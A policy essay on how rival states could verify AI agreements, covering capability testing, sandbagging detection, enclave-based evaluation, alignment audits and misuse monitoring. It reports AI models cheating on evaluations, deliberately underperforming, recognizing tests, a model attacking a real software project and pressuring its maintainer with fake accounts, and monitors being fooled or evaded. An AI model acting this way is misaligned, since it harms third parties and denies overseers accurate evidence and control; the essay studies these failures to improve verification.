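Custody rules can't work for models whose weights a developer has published. Anyone could have downloaded them, nobody has a complete list of the copies, and the developer can't recall them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. A search for the registered hash would find only unmodified copies, and companies often choose these models because they can customize them.

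An agreement could exempt models that are already public and forbid the release of more capable ones. Inspectors would easily notice a public release, but by then they could not recover all the copies. A state could also comply with the custody rule for its strongest model and still lose control of much of its ability, if another developer trained a model on the answers of its public chatbot, a method called distillation, and published the new model's weights. The House committee says that much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers rests on abilities taken from American models. If so, some of those abilities are already in files that anyone can download.

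## Can a rival's model be tested without being handed over?

An agreement might also limit what a model can do, for example by banning any model that can break into a company's network without human help. To check such a limit, a verifier has to test models. This is easy if the developer has published the weights, because a rival can run the model on its own machines for as long as it likes. The owner of a secret model will allow much less access, which limits what a tester can conclude.

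### Levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, testers see only the model's answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word. With white-box access, testers can examine everything inside the model and train it further. In practice, a verifier might get one of four arrangements:

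| Access | What the tester can do | What the test can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Ask questions as a customer | What customers can get from the model; a refusal may hide an ability |
| Interface without safeguards | Put the same questions to a version that rarely refuses | What the model does when it cooperates |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model a little further, then test it again | Abilities that questions alone do not bring out, including some that the developer has hidden |
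| Full weights | Run, examine and change the model without the owner's help | All of the above, without relying on the owner's machines |

The owner gives up more secrecy with each step. A tester may be able to work out a model's size and design from its word probabilities. A version that refuses nothing could help a malicious tester plan a cyberattack. An owner can allow fine-tuning through a controlled interface and keep the weights, but then the tester has to trust that the interface really trains the model.

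Companies already give some outside testers more access than the public gets. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), xAI has shared versions of its models without filters or training to refuse harmful requests. But testers often have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside testers to have white-box access, partly because models increasingly recognize tests and may behave differently in them. These companies chose their testers, and they would presumably offer a rival government less.

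### American tests of Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese models with published weights. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, so the developer could not see the questions or tailor the answers. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing software attacks.

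The tests also corrected the developers' own accounts. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored 42 percent on an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8. DeepSeek's published results put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI (2026) put the gap at eight months. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on a public science test, so the disagreement probably comes more from the choice of tests than from false figures. CAISI had committed to its nine tests in advance, and two of them were not public.

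To combine many tests into one measure, CAISI uses a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of success, so it should succeed 93 percent of the time on tasks where DeepSeek's model succeeds half the time. The margin of error on each score is only 28 points, but it does not account for the possibility that the testers failed to bring out a model's full ability.

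Testing is harder before the weights are public. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 a few days before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of tests, and that the estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on a single set of 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that AISI planned to test the model again once it could get the weights.

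Anyone can check these findings, at least on the public tests, because the weights are openly available. China can't do the same with the leading American models, whose developers keep the weights secret. An agreement between the two countries would therefore need a way to test closed models.

### Why a score is only a lower limit

If a model fails a task, the tester learns only that it failed with those instructions, those tools and that amount of computing. Even a small change in instructions can matter. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which only tells the model to give an explanation, an answer and its confidence in a fixed format. CAISI also tends to get lower scores than other testers on a well-known programming test, and thinks the likely reasons are its instructions, the software that lets the model use tools,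 and its limit on how much text the model can process.

The number of attempts also matters, because a real attacker can keep trying. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten tries. If its true success rate is 10 percent, a tester who tried once would have a 90 percent chance of seeing no success, and one who tried ten times would still have about a 35 percent chance.

Further training can reveal still more ability, so a government that sets a limit on ability would have to act on scores well below that limit. CAISI did not test versions of the models retrained to stop refusing, so its findings on safeguards show only how easily a user can get around them with prompts.

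Other scores are too high. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. Models also cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes models that searched for solutions online or attacked the computers running the test. A score inflated in either way isn't a lower limit on the ability the test was meant to measure, although a model that breaks into the test computer has also shown that it can hack. Before accusing anyone, a verifier would need to read the records of how the model reached its answers.

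### Models that underperform on purpose

If rules limit how capable a model can be, a developer may want its model to do badly on tests. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that AISI found models can sandbag when told to, but had no evidence of them trying it spontaneously. A dishonest developer can train its model to sandbag even if the model wouldn't do so spontaneously.

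*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts could detect models that underperform on purpose. One team prepared five models. It trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password, and gave the three honest ones odd habits, such as using double negatives, to cause confusion. A second team of three or four people had 160 working hours to find the underperformers by reading answers, trying prompts and examining activity inside the models. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They missed one underperformer and suspected all three honest models.

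In the next round, the second team could also train the models. The team found the underperformer it had missed, but still misjudged three of the five models. Even so, training was the most useful method in the experiment. Training on a single correct example from the test restored the full performance of every underperforming model. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove deceit.

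To learn what a model can do, a verifier can fine-tune every model on a few correct examples and use the score afterward, without having to prove deceit. It needs permission to fine-tune and examples of the kind of task being tested, because training on other tasks did not restore the hidden ability. In a test of weapons knowledge, a correct example may itself be secret.

These results may overstate how well the training method works. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with a password may be easier to unlock than one that works out for itself when to underperform. All the hidden abilities also involved questions with clear correct answers. Ten models, split between a practice game and the main game, were too few to estimate a general detection rate.

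Easier checks look for suspicious patterns in the answers. On multiple-choice questions with four options, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 percent right, so a score of 5 percent suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use this to detect faked memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models instructed to do badly. It failed because the models favored certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) examined that preference as a possible sign of deliberate failure. One small model, Llama-3-8B, chose option E or F 58 percent of the time. This could expose a crude attempt, but the hardest models to catch in Taylor and colleagues' experiment had learned to imitate a real weaker model and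 might show no such pattern.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

A developer could also submit a weaker model for testing than the one it uses. Even honest developers often change a model between outside testing and release. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it released the same version that went through the last round of safety tests, but outsiders can't verify this.

Scher and Thiergart propose using trusted execution environments, also called enclaves, to check that the model tested is the same one that serves users. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's operator can't read it. During the test, the chip calculates a hash of the model's weights and code and signs it with a secret key stored in the hardware. It does the same when the model serves users. If the two hashes match, the same model was running both times.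 The verifier can link that hash to the declared training run by repeating parts of the run.

Since developers change their models, Scher and Thiergart also suggest a secure record of every change, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. But a small change to the weights can greatly change what a model does. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, training on one example was enough to restore a hidden ability. A verifier would be safer testing the changed model again.

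If the hardware isn't secure enough, the verifier can use simpler methods. It can repeat some of the developer's reported tests, send inspectors to watch the tests being run, or ask the public version of the model the same questions and compare the scores. These methods are better at catching carelessness than deliberate cheating by a state.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected hash matching to be ready in one to four years, and noted that Nvidia's enclaves worked on only one chip at a time. The enclaves can now work across several chips. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave computing, describes an experiment in which the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, with about 744 billion weights, across eight H200 chips. The testers could examine the model's internal activity, though this took 33 to 38 percent more computing. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting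 of more than 100 researchers and engineers, cautions that enclaves still don't suit the largest models and give limited protection against skilled physical attacks. A matching hash also covers only the chips that report one, so the developer could still run a different model elsewhere.

### When the model and the test are both secret

The tester may have as much to hide as the developer. Questions about pathogens or unpublished software flaws could show a rival what the tester's government knows, and a developer who saw them could train its model to fail exactly those questions.

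In 2026, Google tried a way to keep both sides' secrets. Outside testers evaluated its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model with unpublished questions, some of them from Singapore's AI safety institute. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that the testers could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

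1. One side starts an enclave, and the chip signs a hash of all the software running in it.
2. Each side checks the hash. Most of the software is public, so anyone can rebuild it and confirm that it produces the same hash.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the tester sends in the encrypted questions. Each may hide parts of its own code, as long as those parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
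4. The enclave runs the test, sends summary scores to the tester and shuts down.

The pilot was an advance on a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the British institute used the old public model GPT-2 and five sample questions. CAISI has also signed an agreement with OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software, to study such tests.

Rival states would find it hard to rely on this system. It protects both sides only if the chip makers keep their keys safe and don't conspire with whoever runs the computer. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the testers depended on the chip makers to keep Google out. In a test between the United States and China, the chip makers would be American companies such as Nvidia, Intel and AMD. Some of the lowest-level software on their processors is also closed, so China could not inspect it.

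Scher and Thiergart therefore consider a data center that both sides trust. They do not give a full design, but the data center could resemble the sealed room that Cankaya proposes for checking declared workloads. Both states would guard the room, and no cable would leave it. One state would bring its model's weights, and the other would bring the test questions. The computers would output only an agreed result, such as whether the model solved more than 20 percent of the tasks. Both sides would then watch every disk being destroyed.

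A joint site would also suit tests that involve fine-tuning. Testers often change their methods as they learn about a model, which is difficult if both governments have to approve every line of code beforehand. At the site, inspectors could work directly with the model under strict limits on what they take out. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that the two sides could one day build an AI system they both trust to do the testing.

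The joint site doesn't solve the identity problem, because a state could still bring the wrong model. The verifier would have to compare the hash of the delivered weights with hashes from the data centers where the model runs. Secrecy could also cause disputes, because a state accused of a violation may claim that the tester rigged the questions it wasn't allowed to see. One remedy might be for experts from a third country to review the questions inside the building.

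### Models that nobody has declared

All these methods assume that the verifier knows which model to ask for. A developer can keep its strongest model for internal use and never mention it. In early 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on developing software attacks, while GPT-5.5, the best publicly released model in the comparison, scored 41 percent. A rival that tested only released models could miss that difference. Anthropic had at least announced that Mythos Preview existed, which a state breaking an agreement would not do for its own model.

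Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for the effects of a secret model. If a country used one widely in its economy or armed forces, other governments might notice tasks being automated faster than known models would allow. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that two important uses, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to detect. For those they look to spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews with staff, and they also mention stealing a model to test it.

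Compute accounting might also reveal a large secret training run. If developers had to register the model that each large run produces, the verifier could ask to test the strongest one, released or not. But a developer can give a registered model new abilities through brief fine-tuning, which may take too little chip time to be noticed. A verifier would probably learn of the new version only from its effects or from someone who worked on it.

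## Can one country check that another's model is safe?

A powerful model is less worrying if it is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what its developers intend. An agreement could ban the use of any model that isn't aligned. It could also require developers to follow safety procedures, such as testing each model before their own staff use it, keeping logs of what AI agents do inside the company, and stopping training after a serious incident. A verifier can check these procedures much as an auditor checks a company's accounts. But nobody has a reliable way to check alignment, not even the developers, who have the weights, the training data and every log.

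### What records can settle

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests because a wrong setting had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for such cases. It first had an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the company noticed a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no other cases as serious.

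Logs can show whether a model reached the internet during a past test. In this case, preparing records for an outsider was enough to expose a gap. A foreign inspector could repeat the scan on a random sample of transcripts, but would first need to know that the company had handed over all of them. Network taps could help, because they would show internet traffic with no matching record if the company had deleted a transcript.

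Inspectors can also test whether a procedure works. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat.

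Procedures are only this easy to check if the rules are precise. Anthropic has set a threshold meant to give early warning when AI begins to automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen extensive non-public data. If an evaluator with that much access can't be certain whether a company's models have crossed its threshold, two rival governments would probably argue about it for months. A rule that takes effect at a set number of FLOP would cause fewer disputes.

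### A low risk on weak evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment in its models is unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

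Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because their estimate relies mainly on the models' limited capabilities, it becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. It also depends on capability tests, on which a model may underperform on purpose.

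The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign government would normally see only the public version, so it would have formed too favorable a view of the monitoring.

Giving the evaluator more access doesn't necessarily help the foreign reader. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. The assessment was about research acceleration, but Anthropic has the same reason to hide its training methods. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even the people who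 saw it were unsure what to make of it.

### Models that recognize a test

A verifier that distrusts written reports could watch how the model behaves. A test by Britain's AISI shows both the uses and the limits of this approach. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model did things outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted.

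In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst case with a simulated internet. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and edited it to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

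After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every run, even with 16 edits. An inspector who had only questioned the model would have been reassured by its answers. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The institute then ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. It also read the models' reasoning to see why they stopped when they did.

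| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
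| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Anthropic's newer models look much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its score may not predict what it would do on the real internet.

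A verifier can therefore learn more from a bad result than from a good one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model said it was in a simulation. Good behavior is weak evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. Even if no model ever recognized a test, rare failures would be hard to rule out. A model that misbehaves in 1 percent of tasks has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 test runs without a failure, and a company may give its agents far more tasks than that in a day.

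More realistic tests would help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up whose transcripts the tested models could not reliably tell from real use. The testers found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging research, though the models' awareness of being tested remained a limitation. A foreign tester would find it harder to make tests this realistic, because they would need to know what a company's internal work looks like to imitate it.

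The British researchers also had advantages that a rival state would probably lack. They could read the models' full reasoning, and they compared findings with Anthropic. They still could not determine why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, because they lacked information about its training. The reasoning can also mislead. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. In a similar incident at Anthropic, such reasoning would probably have kept the company's monitor from raising an alarm.

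### Training data that pass the screen

If a model's behavior doesn't settle whether it is safe, a verifier might look at the training data, but harmless-looking data can produce a misaligned model. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model produce training data intended to misalign a small research model. The data had to get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practice against that monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behavior in fiction and role-play.

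The researchers deliberately made the game one-sided, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defenses. The result doesn't show that ordinary training data often have this effect. But an agreement could easily allow developers to practice against the monitor. If both states agree on a public classifier for training data, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, a developer can practice against it and then truthfully prove that every file passed. A secret screen would be harder to fool, but developers would have to accept rejections they couldn't check.

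Deliberate cheating may be less of a concern with safety requirements than with limits on capability, since a state has little reason to want a model that disobeys it. Violations are more likely to come from a developer that skips safety work to save time, and checks on procedures are well suited to catching that.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can see more of a company's safety work from inside the company. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company admit *embedded evaluators*, an outside team with ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan without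 waiting for its competitors.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. The consulting firm Accenture will also supply evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It also says that no standards exist yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

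Critics doubt that evaluators who work inside a company at its invitation can act as inspectors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank supervisors have power because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also expects that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company employees they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke.

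In its reviews, METR told Anthropic and the public that a central safety argument was inadequate, which is some evidence against the charge that reviewers are too close to developers. But the reviews support Gyges's point about authority, since Jurkovic and colleagues could publish only because Anthropic chose not to use its veto.

Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, raises a more basic difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks that companies' claims about keeping control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no settled methods exist for measuring the risk. She would rather have evaluators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions. This would help a foreign government more than a verdict it has to take on trust, but only if companies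 redact much less than Anthropic did in November.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted some outside scrutiny at home by joining the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But rival states seem unlikely to accept each other's embedded evaluators, who would see the training methods that companies most want to hide. Amodei doesn't propose that they do so. In his plan, coordination with authoritarian governments is a separate, later step, and he expects verification to be difficult. Domestic evaluators would not reassure the other country, because China has no reason to trust an American team that Anthropic chose, and the United States would have even less reason to trust a team that Beijing appointed.

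Rivals might accept visits with a narrower purpose. Inspectors could bring an agreed list of questions, such as whether the developer ran the required tests and whether it stopped training after an incident. They would open a random sample of records whose hashes the developer had registered beforehand. The inspectors would learn little about how to build a better model, but they would also learn little about whether the model is aligned.

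### What a safety case would let a foreigner check

A developer can also write a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An early example is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". The 2026 *Risk Report* makes its case about misalignment in eight claims. The third is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause misalignment, the way it trained these models, and its alignment tests.

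A foreign reviewer could assess the logic without traveling. For instance, the reviewer could point out that the experience with earlier models and the tests of the current ones could both be wrong if models recognize tests. If two methods each miss a misaligned model 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it 4 percent of the time. If both fail for the same reason, the figure could be as high as 20 percent. Anthropic lists among the limitations that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

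A reviewer with access to the records could confirm that the tests took place and gave the reported results, and a reviewer with access to the model could repeat them. Inspectors could also play the part of a rogue model, as METR's researcher did, to challenge the claim that safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophic harm. But the developer chooses which evidence goes into the case, and a reviewer abroad can't know what it left out. The reviewer also can't establish that good test results mean the model is aligned, since the developer can't establish that either.

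A safety case would still let inspectors hold a developer to specific claims. If the developer states that a model passed a certain test on a certain date, and inspectors find from the logs that the test never took place, they have proof of a false declaration. Inspectors might also find that a model is misaligned even though the developer ran every test honestly. The model would be dangerous, but the developer would not have broken its commitments unless the agreement required the model to be aligned.

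## Can the use of released AI systems be monitored?

A model that passed every test before its release can still help someone steal data or design a missile, so governments may also want to agree on how people use AI. How much of this use anyone can observe depends on where the model runs. A developer that serves a model from its own data centers can record every question and answer. If the weights are public, users can run the model on machines that the developer cannot monitor. A model inside a drone may run without a network connection.

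### What a company can see

A company that hosts a model can log each user's text, account, payment details and internet address. Automated classifiers scan the text and block some requests or flag them for staff. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse the company found this way between December 2025 and August 2026, including spying, fraud and weapons development.

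Large campaigns leave the clearest evidence. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July that it attributes to people linked to Alibaba, who were collecting Claude's answers to train Alibaba's models. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Customer identity checks did little to stop this. The users had disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, and routed their traffic through home internet connections. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

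Classifiers can also catch a single request. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic investigated and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform used a service that stores no data, which hid the content of the conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days and later began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Each company sees only the part of a project that passes through its service.

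Users can also hide a project by dividing it up. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. A group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets spread its work over many sessions to hide its project.

Some of an operation may be done without the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russians ran a fake research center in Latin America. Much of what it published was original work by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

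Companies can only report the misuse they have found, so these cases don't show what share of misuse goes undetected. A foreign government would also have to take the findings on trust. Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it accuses.

### Checking which model answered

Users often can't tell which model they are talking to. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. An inspector who had signed up as a customer would probably have been misled too.

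If two governments agreed that companies may serve only models on an approved list, a data center's operator would declare which listed model runs on which chips. The verifier could check this with the taps, random samples and sealed computers that Cankaya proposes for declared workloads. The verifier would learn only whether the answers match, and users' messages would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. With these checks, Claude's answers would not have matched Kimi's, and a tap on the outside connection would have recorded the requests leaving.

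Sampling works well for this rule because a company that serves an unapproved model to the public will do so many times. If the unapproved model writes 1 percent of the answers, checking 459 answers at random gives a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that it wrote. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) argues that even armed forces could use such a system, because it could show that they follow a rule without revealing where their computers are.

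But the operator would have to store every message for as long as the verifier might ask for it. A service that promises customers it will store nothing, like the one in the chikungunya case, could not keep that promise.

### Why purpose is harder to judge

Computers can check a model's identity by comparing files and answers, but the purpose of a request depends on what the person plans to do with the answer. Harack and colleagues give the example of searching software for weaknesses. A specialist who wants to fix them and a criminal who wants to exploit them may type the same words and get the same answer.

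Anthropic met this problem in a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The applicant wanted to identify a gene whose removal weakens the virus, so the classifier did not block the request. But the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen what the gene does. In the chikungunya case, staff were worried partly because of who was going to carry out the research, which was a military institute. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and the scientists may not know what their work is for. The Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their research was basic or defensive.

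Random sampling is also much weaker here, because a few conversations may be enough to do serious harm. Suppose a service answers a billion requests a day and 100 of them belong to a forbidden weapons project. A random sample of a million requests would have only about a 10 percent chance of including any of them. The sealed computers could instead run a classifier on every request. But if it wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand, it would raise about a million false alarms a day, and people could resolve many of them only by reading users' messages.

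Cankaya considers the hardest violation to detect to be the use of an approved model for a banned purpose, and argues that a system able to catch it could also catch unapproved models and secret training. The design would preserve the text needed to search for such use. In the orthopoxvirus case, though, Anthropic had the text and still could not tell what the research was for.

An agreement could avoid some of these judgments by allowing only approved users, such as security companies, to make sensitive requests. A verifier could check that no other accounts received answers to such requests. But a government could put its own hackers on the list of approved users and claim they were defenders.

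### After a download

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer receives no logs and has no account to ban. The user can also leave out any classifier that the developer ran alongside the model. Anthropic describes how a consultant, probably based in Mali, used Claude to write software for the country's intelligence service. The resulting surveillance system covers about 25 million SIM cards and runs entirely on local machines with a local language model. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's role in developing the system but did not affect the finished product.

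A verifier would have to rely on indirect evidence. People who run their own models often use hosted ones as well, and the company hosting them may see part of the project. Anthropic learned about the Malian system because the consultant had written it with Claude. It also found a researcher in China who was developing software for planning attacks on air defenses and had connected it to a model on an internal network. Anthropic would have seen neither project if the developers had used only downloaded models.

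Text on the internet gives little evidence of which model wrote it. A company could keep a searchable record of everything its models write, but Harack and colleagues point out that a user can alter the text before publishing it. No such record exists for a model running on a private computer. A verifier may therefore see a wave of propaganda or a cyberattack without being able to establish whether a model was used, or which one.

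Governments could also require monitored data centers to run only approved models. This would stop people from running other downloaded models in those data centers, but not on their own computers. The rule would also disrupt companies, which would need approval for every customized version of an open model. Harack and colleagues doubt that such a strict rule would be practical.

Developers could also make open models very hard to modify, so that a model that was safe at release stays safe. Researchers have had some early success, but nobody knows whether the protection would hold against a skilled and determined attacker. Such protection could also make verification harder, because testers could no longer use fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities.

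### Models inside weapons

Harack and colleagues conclude that detailed rules for mobile devices with AI face severe political obstacles when the devices are as sensitive as weapons. They expect that five years of serious effort could make rules for data centers verifiable, but would improve verification for AI weapons only from "very limited" to "limited". The main reason is that almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it, so states don't want foreign inspectors to look inside.

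An inspector can't tell how autonomous a weapon is by looking only at the outside. Anthropic describes a group of Russian freelancers who used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones. A small language model on board was meant to choose targets, including people, and order the detonation without human approval. The group tested the system in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Such a drone needs a camera and a small computer, but a drone that waits for a pilot's permission can have the same parts and may differ by only a few lines of code.

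Inspectors could learn more if they were allowed to examine the software, but its owner could install a different version the next day. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem. The promise by Presidents Trump and Xi that humans will take part in military decisions that use AI would be hard to verify for the same reason. A state could solve the problem by building weapons whose software nobody can change, but armed forces need to update their software, sometimes frequently.

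Harack and colleagues consider four things that a state might try to prove about a weapon:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| The AI on board cannot fire the weapon | Inspection of the design and of the weapons themselves | Exposes military secrets; a remote AI system could still give the order |
| The hardware is too weak for full autonomy | Measurements of computing power, memory and power supply | Exposes military secrets |
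| The weapon contains an approved model | A hash of the loaded model, or a chip that runs only licensed models | Secure versions of this hardware do not exist yet |
| The state used the weapon lawfully | Records of each use, which the state opens later | Exposes military operations; computers can't easily apply the laws of war |

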